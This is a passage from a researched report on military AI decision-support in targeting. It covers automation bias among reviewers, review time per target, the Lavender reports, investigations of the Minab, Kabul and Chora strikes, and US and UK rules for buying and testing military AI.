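Reviewers may become less alert as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

When a system is usually right, most of a good reviewer's objections can be wrong. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong. A good reviewer catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5% of the 980 correct ones, making 59 objections, of which 10 are right and 49 are wrong. The review has halved the number of mistaken strikes, which may well be worth 49 delays. But an impatient headquarters sees that about five in six objections were wrong, and the reviewer may also lose confidence in them.

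People can trust a system too much or too little, and accounts of the Vincennes disaster differ on which happened. Wood blames the disaster partly on overconfidence in the ship's combat system, whereas Kahn and colleagues say the system correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew overruled it. If Kahn and colleagues are right, a rule that crews should distrust their computers would not have helped.

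### Whether explanations help

Showing reviewers why a system made its recommendation may improve their decisions without helping them catch its errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 240 people who judged used-car prices with the help of an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. People who saw written explanations made more accurate decisions, but they also followed the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was right three times out of four, following it more often would raise accuracy even if nobody became better at spotting mistakes.

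Some participants also saw what the photographs and the specifications each suggested. When the two agreed, people followed the overall advice more often, even though the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not they agreed. When the two disagreed, seeing the disagreement did not change people's decisions. The truck's file poses a similar problem because it combines a picture, a radio signal and a radar image. In a real war, agreement between independent sources is often good evidence, so it would be unfair to call everyone who trusts it biased, but ignoring a disagreement is harder to excuse.

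Other research has mostly reached similar conclusions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations based on features, on examples and on both, and found no evidence that any of them improved reliance over advice alone. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance but explanations did not improve it further. Romeo and Conti's research review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), concludes that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to reduce automation bias. That combination is worrying for a military because an officer could become more comfortable with a wrong nomination.

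Contrary evidence comes from work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026). They found that people weigh the effort of reading an explanation against its likely benefit, and that explanations that are easy to understand reduce over-reliance. The two sets of findings are compatible if explanations help only when they make the recommendation easier to check. An analyst can look up "radio signal from this street at 13:58", but a heat map over the truck's roof gives them nothing to look up and may only make the label look more scientific.

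### What makes review work better

Romeo and Conti find that people are less complacent when they put more effort into verification, and they recommend designs that encourage independent checks. One approach is to have people think before they see the AI's answer, or ask for it themselves. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced people's over-reliance on AI when planning healthy meals, though Mishra and colleagues note that they require more effort from users.

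*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports steep drops in face-matching performance when the AI was wrong. It also cites preliminary evidence for using AI only as a second opinion, but this can't be enough by itself. Holbrook's participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

It would also be awkward to arrange in targeting, since the software's flag is usually the officer's only reason for looking at the truck. But a headquarters could give a second analyst the raw video without the label or score and ask what the vehicle is. The analyst in the last section who saw the driver unloading bread was useful because she had looked at something other than the recommendation.

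Militaries could test whether human review works by adding known false nominations to the queue during exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests of AI models reveal little about how people use them under stress, time pressure and military hierarchy. The experiments with cadets and online volunteers have the same limitation, since no participant had to contradict a superior officer while short of sleep.

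### How much time reviewers have

The figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war comes from fact sheets and other statements by US military units (Defense One, 2026). This is an average of about one target every 86 seconds.

That is the pace of the whole campaign, not the time anyone spent on each target. Many people can review targets at once. If $R$ reviewers each work $h$ hours a day, and each of $N$ targets needs $k$ separate reviews, the average time for a review is:

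$$t = \frac{R \times h}{N \times k}$$

If 20 reviewers work 12-hour shifts and one of them checks each target, they have about 14 minutes per target, or seven minutes per review if every target needs two. With single checks, five reviewers would have under four minutes per target, and 200 would have more than two hours. The number of reviewers in the Iran campaign is not public, so nobody outside the military can say which case is closest. The Army's well-known 20-person targeting cell comes from exercises, and its members had other work besides checking targets.

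Much of the checking may also have happened before the war. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says that the first day's strikes came from a long-standing target list. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the campaign as the result of months and in some cases years of planning against these targets. So 86 seconds is a poor estimate of how long anyone considered a particular building. But a building's use can change after somebody approves it as a target, an issue that the strike on a school in Minab has raised.

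The pace remained high after the first day. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by the civilian harm monitor Airwars, estimates that the United States and Israel together hit about 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours. The American figure comes from a military announcement of more than 2,000 targets in four days. The Israeli figure assumes that Israel kept hitting 500 targets a day, the number it announced for the first day. CSIS puts Israel's first-day total higher, at more than 750. Airwars also warns that targets, strikes and bombs are different units, since one target may take several strikes and one strike may use several bombs.

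For comparison, Airwars calculates that Israel hit about 478 targets a day in the first weeks of the Gaza war, and that the American-led coalition against Islamic State took six months to hit about 3,000. Israel did announce 1,600 targets on one day in Lebanon in 2024, but the rate soon dropped.

By CSIS's count, the American strike rate in Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after the tenth day. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, or roughly 340 a day. At 400 a day, each of the 20 reviewers in the example would have 36 minutes per target. They might need that time more than they did earlier in the campaign. CSIS thinks the original target list was running out, and staff have to identify and validate new targets from scratch.

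General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, told an audience in 2026 that his command had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", as Lyngaas reports. If "dynamically" has its usual military meaning, staff would have found or developed those targets during operations. Planning from years earlier would then help little, and the number of reviewers on shift would matter a great deal.

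### The reports about Lavender

The best-known claims about hurried review concern Israel's war in Gaza. Abraham (2024) reported in *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the Israeli army had used an AI system of the same name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. His sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and its list included as many as 37,000 people at one point. Fortune says it could not verify the sources' claims.

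Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reprints one source's account that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The army reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch very few of these errors, since a man wrongly marked as a militant passes the check.

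The IDF, Israel's military, denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. In its reply to the Guardian, it called the software "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own rules.

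Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues also consider the reports of seconds-long review "likely incorrect" and attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. If they are right, the problem lies higher in the chain of command, because a commander who accepts a lower confidence level accepts more mistakes, however long an analyst spends on each file.

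The Israeli military's denial and the reports conflict over what the software does. They conflict less over human review, because officers can ignore a directive that requires independent examination. Records of which files each officer opened, and for how long, could settle much of the dispute, but the military has not published any.

If the reports are accurate, lack of time is a weak excuse for twenty-second reviews. Spending ten minutes on each of the 37,000 people would take about 6,200 hours, or under 11 days for 50 analysts working 12-hour days. The reviews would then have been short largely because of choices about how many analysts to assign and how fast to strike.

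### When a reviewer could defend an approval

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two failures that a forum might treat differently. In weak automation bias, which the article associates with negligence, people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence that was easy to check. In strong automation bias, they follow it despite knowing of contrary evidence. An officer who never opened the video of the bread delivery would show the weak kind. An officer who heard the analyst's objection and approved the strike because the score was 87 would show the strong kind, unless they had another reason to discount the bread.

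Whether an officer can catch the system's errors depends on the conditions they work under. An officer with three minutes cannot watch ten minutes of video, and one who sees only the language model's summary cannot discover that the detector's second-ranked label was "crane truck". Just Security questions whether approving a final output without looking at the underlying data or the steps in between amounts to meaningful control. To make their own judgement, reviewers need at least one source that the recommendation does not already include, and enough time to look at it.

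Training has to cover the particular system's mistakes. The aircraft experiments suggest that general familiarity with AI could even make people trust it too readily, while the cadets' response to test results is more encouraging. An officer who knows that the detector confuses crane trucks with launchers knows what to look for in the picture. Practice at identifying vehicles without the software probably matters too, because people who doubt their own ability have little basis for disagreeing with it.

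Reviewers also need to be able to reject the system's recommendations. Abraham's sources described a sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, with no requirement to check why the machine had made its choices. Kahn and colleagues point out that if senior officers write standing procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those officers. The same is true if a headquarters sets a daily quota that leaves reviewers no time to question the output, or treats every objection as a delay.

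A forum doesn't need to understand the model to investigate whether reviewers catch its errors. It can ask how many nominations the reviewers rejected, what happened to the officers who rejected them, and how many planted errors the reviewers caught in exercises. If a unit approved all of its last thousand nominations, the system may have made no errors, but more likely nobody was really reviewing them. The officer whose name is on the file should then have to explain the approval, and the commander who set the number of reviewers and the pace of their work should have to explain those decisions.

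## What could investigators establish after strikes that killed civilians?

A forum can put such questions to officers and commanders only if somebody has investigated the strike and is willing to report what they found. An American missile hit a school in Iran in 2026, an American drone killed an aid worker and nine other civilians in Kabul in 2021, and Dutch forces bombed a walled compound at Chora, in Afghanistan, in 2007. Only the school strike has prompted an official inquiry into whether AI was at fault. The questions for each strike are what records existed, who investigated, what they published and who faced consequences.

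### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, explosions destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The most detailed reconstruction is Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The school shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guard base, and its building had belonged to the base until it became a school more than a decade earlier. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were asking parents by phone to collect their children.

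Counts of the dead differ. Doctors at the local hospital estimated at least 108 bodies by that evening and thought the real number was higher. Iranian state media soon reported 168 dead, according to the Associated Press, but Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, writes that state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, 25 senators cited reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children (U.S. Senate, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children.

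Airwars spent months checking identities and confirmed 157 of the dead by name: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. It puts the total between 157 and 168. This is probably the best count because it relies on named people, and it is inconsistent with a toll of 168 children. Iran made this work difficult by shutting down the internet on the first day and keeping most foreign journalists out, and families were afraid to speak.

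Recent satellite pictures showed that the building had changed. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. An American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. According to press reports summarised by the senators, the analyst recorded this in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the database staff use to develop targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database. In a separate letter, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the Pentagon kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. He asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns and gave Hegseth three weeks to reply.

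Cohen's sources say the databases also carried more general warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed those warnings and approved the strikes. Two of them say the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the warnings were in the Pentagon's target-development platform and called for staff to verify the intelligence again.

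Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* is more sympathetic to the reviewers. It argues that people with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared old satellite photos with current ones. Both accounts could be right. A warning that a file is old is a good reason to check a newer photo, even though it doesn't reveal that there is a school on the site.

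The military learned fairly quickly that it was responsible. Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. A general from outside CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, led the investigation and submitted a report in April, which CENTCOM then kept.

Cohen's sources also say that by early July nobody had ordered the last phase of the military's damage assessment. Analysts normally assess the damage from a strike in three phases. For this strike, they finished the first two within a week, which was enough to establish that an American strike had hit the school. In the third phase, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually examines all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The sources call its omission unprecedented for such a notable strike. They also say CENTCOM let only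 a handful of officers see the interviews with service members, even though commanders who were still bombing Iran could have learned from them.

A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase, because agencies that might have had a role in the strike should not investigate it. This is a reasonable argument for excluding the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose outdated information caused the error, according to Kaine's letter, but a poor one for keeping the findings from officers who were choosing the next targets. The official attributed the later delay to the number of possible mistakes, some of them years old.

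The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. In June, Hegseth promised to release the report "when the appropriate time is right". Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The public, the last forum in the chain of delegation, voted on 3 November without the report. The Pentagon has not publicly disciplined anyone for the strike.

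### AI's part in the Minab strike

American forces used the Maven Smart System in the opening attack. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. It added that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. In May, Lyngaas wrote that it was still unclear whether AI had contributed to the error. Semafor's sources blame people, while O'Connor, summarising several media reports that cite US officials, lists over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings as causes.

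Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

AI probably did not cause the original mistake. The building became a school before Project Maven existed, and people failed to update the database. But software could have made the consequences worse by pulling the old entry into the first day's plan, ranking it highly, or showing the commander a summary that left out the age of the intelligence. No public evidence shows whether any of this happened.

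Palantir's statement may well be correct. If the alert was on the screen and a commander dismissed it, the software did what it was supposed to do. But "no evidence" is not very reassuring while the Pentagon keeps most of the evidence secret. People could also have relied too much on AI even if the software worked as designed, since they can trust a program to have checked something it never checked.

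### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul, killing Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The military had followed the car for about eight hours and mistook the containers of water Ahmadi was loading into it for explosives.

General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike". New York Times reporters then found security-camera footage of Ahmadi filling containers with water at the office, interviewed his colleagues, and published their findings on 10 September. A week later the Pentagon admitted that all ten dead were civilians. The Associated Press points out that this took less than a month, far less time than Minab has taken. The comparison gives the Pentagon too much credit,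 because military analysts had concluded within hours that the strike had killed children, according to records the New York Times later obtained through a lawsuit.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, investigated next. He found no violation of the law and blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Said saw a child near the car in drone video from two minutes before the launch, though he thought a viewer could easily have missed the child at the time. He presented his conclusions at a press conference, but the Pentagon kept the full report classified. That December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted a recommendation to punish nobody.

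Just Security raises a "very real possibility" that an algorithm flagged Ahmadi's car, since the military had used Maven and similar systems to look for signs of car bombs. It offers no direct evidence, and Said found people at fault. But Said's report is classified, so outsiders cannot rule out the possibility.

The records in this case were good. The video that analysts misread during the strike later allowed an investigator to find the child, and the analysts were available to explain what they thought they were seeing. Even so, the official account stood until reporters disproved it.

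### The compound at Chora

In June 2007, Dutch troops fought the Taliban for several days around Chora, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. On the night of 16 to 17 June, Dutch forces bombed a walled residential compound, killing civilians inside. Dutch prosecutors examined the fighting and opened no criminal case. Survivors and relatives sued the Dutch state, and the Hague District Court ruled in their favour on 23 November 2022, more than 15 years after the attack.

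The state argued that the Taliban had been using the compound. The court held that the state had not adequately shown why its forces could treat the compound as a military target when they bombed it. It therefore ruled the bombing unlawful and held the state liable for compensation, without having to find that any pilot or commander had meant to kill civilians.

The missing justification was central to the state's defeat. Forces may attack a building only if it is a military objective, and only the state could disclose what intelligence the Dutch commanders had that night. It made little difference to the families whether officers had never written down their reasons, had lost the records, or had kept them secret.

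This was a first-instance judgment in a civil case, so it does not settle the law for other countries. But it gives defence ministries a practical reason to keep decision records. A ministry that could offer such a court only a software score would probably do no better than the Dutch state did. Video from the night of the strike and an officer's note of gunfire from the roof might satisfy it.

### Records, explanations and the will to publish

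| | Minab, 2026 | Kabul, 2021 | Chora, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Records** | An analyst's remark from 2019, later reviews, and warnings about old intelligence | Hours of drone video | Too little in court to justify the target |
| **Investigators** | A general from outside CENTCOM | Reporters, then the Air Force inspector general | Prosecutors, then a civil court |
| **Published** | No official findings by 26 November 2026 | A summary of the findings, but not the full report | A public judgment |
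| **Consequences** | None announced | No punishment | State liable for compensation |

Better records might have changed the outcome at Chora, where the state either lacked the evidence or did not produce it. At Minab, the military had the crucial fact on file for almost seven years, but in the wrong database. A link between the two databases might have saved the school. But officials know enough about the remark and the warnings to describe them to reporters, so a lack of records does not explain why the Pentagon has published nothing.

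The Pentagon already had at least a partial account of both the Minab and Kabul strikes, and the difficulty of explaining AI does not explain why it withheld them. The reported causes of the Minab strike are an uncorrected database and rushed commanders, which any member of Congress could understand. In Kabul, investigators could ask the analysts why they had mistaken water for explosives. People are not perfectly transparent either, and the analysts' answers may have been incomplete or self-serving, but investigators could check them against the video.

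An opaque model would make it easier to withhold information. In July, President Trump said of Minab that he did not think "anybody is ever going to be able to say what happened there", as Cohen reports. Investigators had submitted their report about three months earlier. If an AI system had recommended the school, a claim like that might be partly true, and outsiders would struggle to tell a technical limit from an excuse. A forum could still ask for facts that don't depend on explaining the model, such as how old the newest picture in the file was, which warnings appeared, and who dismissed them.

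### What AI adds to an investigator's task

An investigator first has to find out whether AI was involved. More than nine months after Minab, the public still does not know. Just Security proposes that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose which algorithms contributed to an incident of civilian harm, and when, even if they only supported a human decision. This would be easier than explaining a model, and it would replace much of the guesswork about cases like Kabul.

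Gary Corn, a former deputy legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry like the one into Minab would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system. Lyngaas adds that commanders or their advisers have to know where their information comes from. An investigator can interview a human analyst about a report, but judging whether people should have trusted a software recommendation requires test results from similar conditions, a list of the weaknesses that staff knew about, and a copy of what was on the screen, all of which an investigator in Kabul could do without.

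The evidence may also disappear sooner than drone video, because engineers keep retraining models. Someone has to archive the model, the databases and the rest of the decision record as soon as there is a credible report of civilian deaths, and may need a company's help to do it.

Software can repeat one fault across a campaign, so investigators have to look beyond the strike that prompted their inquiry. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that design flaws can easily cause outsized problems when machines do so much of the turning of intelligence into recommendations. This concern applies to Minab whether or not AI chose the school, because other entries in the same database may be just as old.

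Investigators could check a random sample of targets to estimate how many files were out of date, without anyone having to explain an algorithm. Suppose they compared 200 of the campaign's 13,000 targets with recent pictures and found that 10 of the files were badly out of date. That is 5%, or about 650 targets across the campaign, though with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from about 300 to 1,200. Many of those places might still have been military, so this would not be a count of wrongful strikes, but it would show investigators how much more checking they had to do.

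Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, considers this kind of follow-up more important than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He told O'Connor that AI could speed up such errors if it simply copies current military tasks. A military that doesn't examine the results of its strikes cannot tell whether its software is making those results better or worse. The United States had offices for this work, but it has cut most of their staff since 2025.

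### The US offices that assess civilian harm

In 2022, after criticism of earlier strikes, the Pentagon adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, and Congress directed it to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. According to ProPublica, the idea was to place specialists in targeting teams to help prevent mistakes as well as count them. The programme was still starting up when Hegseth took over the Pentagon in 2025. Current and former staff say that officials scrapped it because it did not fit the new emphasis on "lethality".

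According to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026), the centre went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, a figure from an unreleased Pentagon report. An unnamed official told The Intercept that CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. The Pentagon also asked Congress for a repeal in May 2025, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, later told the Army's leadership that it had defunded the programme and was breaking the law.

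In May, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published an evaluation of the action plan. It found that the department had not fully achieved any of the plan's objectives by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, and that 133 planned actions were incomplete (The Intercept, 2026). According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the watchdog concluded that the cuts may violate federal law. Just Security says that they do, and also questions the watchdog's independence, because the administration dismissed the previous inspector general and has ties to the new one. If anything, those ties make the criticism more credible, because an inspector general close to the administration would have little reason to exaggerate its failures.

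A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the Minab strike was a natural result of these changes, but that is hard to establish because the database was wrong for years before Hegseth arrived, including when the centre was fully staffed. The cuts may still have removed a chance to catch the mistake. Schools belong on no-strike lists, and Wes Bryant, who ran civilian-harm assessments at the centre, said the cuts stopped its work on updating those lists, which people at the Pentagon already knew were out of date.

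The smaller offices have a growing backlog. In August 2026 the Pentagon sent Congress its annual report on civilian casualties in 2025. Officials told The Intercept that the report counts 153 civilians killed by American strikes in Yemen that spring, while the independent Yemen Data Project counts at least 238. Another 15 attacks in Yemen were still under review more than a year later.

Iran will produce many more cases. Airwars recorded reports of civilian harm there on each of the first 40 days of the war. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told senators that his command had used 13,629 munitions and had one active civilian casualty investigation, into Minab. If 300 reports needed a proper assessment and each took one person two weeks, the old CENTCOM team of ten could finish in about 14 months. One person would need more than 11 years, and by then few of the software versions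 involved would probably still exist.

The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant to speed up its work. The assistant could help sort reports or match dates and places with strike logs, but it could also reject a true report of civilian deaths. The centre now has fewer staff and records with which to catch such a mistake.

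## Can defence ministries control AI systems that companies own?

Investigators can rerun the version of a program that nominated a target only if somebody kept a copy. When a company owns the program, the defence ministry may have no right to keep one. A minister can give a colonel orders and punish the colonel for ignoring them, but has no such power over a company's engineers. The ministry has to rely on its contracts and its importance as a customer, though the minister still answers to parliament for the results.

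### Rules for American forces

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles under which its use of AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. "Reliable" means that each system has well-defined uses and is tested for them throughout its life. The principles apply to both combat and office work, so they cover decision-support systems.

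They are department policy rather than law, and they set no maximum error rate. They also deal more with how engineers build a system than with what it did on a particular day. A program could probably satisfy them without storing a decision record for the truck beside the warehouse, and nobody would have to explain why that truck scored 87.

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in 2023, is stricter but narrower. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) summarise its main requirements in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Weapons with autonomous functions must undergo rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic tests. Senior officials must approve them before formal development and fielding, and any AI in them must follow the 2020 principles. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls.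 The directive binds Pentagon staff, although the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

The directive covers only weapons, including "semi-autonomous" ones that attack only what a person has selected. Its testing rules apply to software inside a missile that finds and ranks targets for the operator. Maven runs on headquarters computers and recommends targets for many different weapons, so it probably falls outside the directive. The same target-finding software could therefore need more testing inside a missile than on the computer of an analyst who uses it to nominate hundreds of targets.

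The newest American policy instead prioritises rapid deployment. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. It tells officials to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a main criterion for buying them. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

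This strategy includes decision support. One of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is developing AI agents for everything from "campaign planning to kill chain execution". Project leaders report every month on how fast they deploy software, and the department also plans to measure the software's use and its effect on missions. The memo does not require error rates, decision records or explanations of outputs.

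Two of its orders could still help with accountability. One gives each leading project a single accountable leader, whom a forum can question. The other requires program managers to insist on documented connections between components, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. A ministry has more leverage over a supplier it can easily replace.

The memo's passage headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" covers ideological bias in models and suppliers' limits on military use, but not testing or traceability. The memo does not repeal the 2020 principles or the directive, but it orders the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. If a thorough test would take three months and the deadline is 30 days, officials know their superiors will measure whether they met the deadline rather than how thoroughly they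 tested.

### Fewer independent testers

The Pentagon had already cut the staff of its operational test office, DOT&E, which Congress created in 1983 to judge new weapons independently. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He also ended its contractor support. The Pentagon said the office was doing redundant work and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

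The armed services have their own test agencies, so the cut did not end operational testing. But those agencies belong to the services that want the equipment, and DOT&E's job is to check their work. If its list of programmes stayed the same length, each remaining staff member had about twice as many to follow. The office still published an annual report in 2026. Federal law still requires operational tests before a major weapon programme goes into full production, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive that requirement. But a language model that the Pentagon rents and updates every few months may never reach full production.

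### Britain's directive

Britain's rules are in JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers object-recognition software and AI in decision-support tools, among other things, so it would apply to a British equivalent of Maven. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones, so it is fairly easy to see what staff have to do.

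Many of its provisions on data and testing are compulsory. Staff must record where data came from and keep all data that influences the output under version control. They must test the system across its intended conditions, including realistic edge cases. After an update, they must test both old and new behaviour, which would reveal whether a detector that had learned to recognise snow-covered launchers could no longer recognise those in the desert. They must also monitor performance during use and withdraw a system that behaves unacceptably.

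The directive's requirements for explanation are weaker. Models "should" be interpretable to a degree that suits their use, and should give measures of uncertainty. The directive accepts that explaining an individual decision can be "difficult or impossible", and concludes that performance is what matters. This is close to Nathan Wood's position and, like his, can leave a court without an explanation of a particular strike.

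Some of the most useful safeguards for a strike are also only recommendations. Staff should identify other sources of information when an AI system advises an operator, and a subject expert should check the system's output when the decision is risky. The directive does not expressly require a log of each recommendation the system makes, though monitoring its performance would be hard without one.

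The directive requires projects with the most serious ethical risks to get approval from the ministry's second most senior official or, exceptionally, from a minister. Each major branch of the ministry must also send that official a yearly statement of assurance, with auditable evidence. The stated aim is to assure ministers "and thereby" Parliament that the use of AI is safe and complies with policy. American project leaders, by contrast, report monthly on the speed of their projects.

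It is less certain how much of this happens in practice. The directive's cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools it depends on do not exist yet. Staff who cannot meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing the risk, and older systems have to comply only as far as possible. The directive is ministry policy, so it binds a supplier only if a contract includes its requirements.

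### What a supplier can keep to itself

Suppose a ministry rents the launcher detector from a company that runs it on its own servers. After the strike on the bread truck, an investigator wants to know whether the company trained the detector on pictures of bread trucks. The company may refuse to share the training data. The investigator then asks to rerun the version used in the strike, which requires its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The ministry never had a copy, and the company has since replaced that version.

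The ministry might also have only the company's advertised accuracy, not the full test results. If the contract does not require notice of updates, the company could install a new version while officers keep relying on tests of the old one. The inputs and outputs for the truck may be in a log on the company's servers. Without a right to that log, the ministry has to ask for it, and the company may already have deleted it.

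Goussac and Boulanin point out that buying "AI as a service", with continuous updates from the supplier, undermines the assumption that a ministry buys a finished product and tests it once. Companies have good reasons for some secrecy, because weights and training data may be the most valuable things they own and a leak could help a competitor or an enemy. One compromise is escrow, in which an independent party stores a copy of each version and releases it only in agreed circumstances, such as an official investigation.

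CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that the UK Ministry of Defence's standard contract terms, which were written for patents, designs and technical documents, do not cover training data, model weights, evaluation datasets or configuration files. JSP 936 says that contracts "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models, but the ministry has not yet turned this into standard clauses.

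Britain has made defence buying much faster. Software and AI have gone through a three-month route since April 2026, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million used to take an average of 6.5 years. CSIS thinks AI needs better contracts as well as quicker ones. A company has little reason to hand over model weights or logs once it has won the contract, so a ministry that signs quickly and negotiates these rights later may have to pay a lot for them.

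In the United States, the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and what happens if a system cannot be used ethically. The 2026 strategy set different standard language, giving officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. That phrase defines what the military may do with a model but gives it no right to learn how often the model is wrong. One contract could easily contain both kinds of clause.

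Goussac and Boulanin make three main proposals. States should build their commitments on responsible AI into each stage of procurement, especially requirements and contracts. They should publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test methods. They should also discuss procurement with one another. Goussac and Boulanin add that ministries need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, either in-house or through a trusted third party.

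| Missing from the ministry | Proposal that would help | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | Published documentation standards | A supplier could describe the data without handing it over |
| **Model weights** | None directly | The ministry would need its own copy or an escrow agreement |
| **Test results** | Contracts that say what a supplier must prove, and independent tests | Ministries need enough skilled testers |
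| **Notice of updates** | Contracts that require new assessments as a system changes | Somebody has to define how large a change counts |
| **Rights to logs** | Published expectations on traceability | The report does not say what to log or for how long |

Independent testing is probably the most valuable of these, because it does not require access to a model's internals. In November 2025 Britain's defence ministry launched the AI Model Arena, a pilot that tests models for performance, reliability, robustness and security. CSIS says the Arena still needs permanent funding, secure facilities and a way to use its results in checks after deployment.

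The proposals depend on ministries knowing enough to use their new rights. A parliamentary inquiry in 2025 found that AI expertise had little influence on British buying decisions. An official who does not know what a false-alarm rate is will probably not ask for one. Closer work with companies, which Goussac and Boulanin otherwise welcome, could then let suppliers decide what the military needs.

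### The Anthropic dispute

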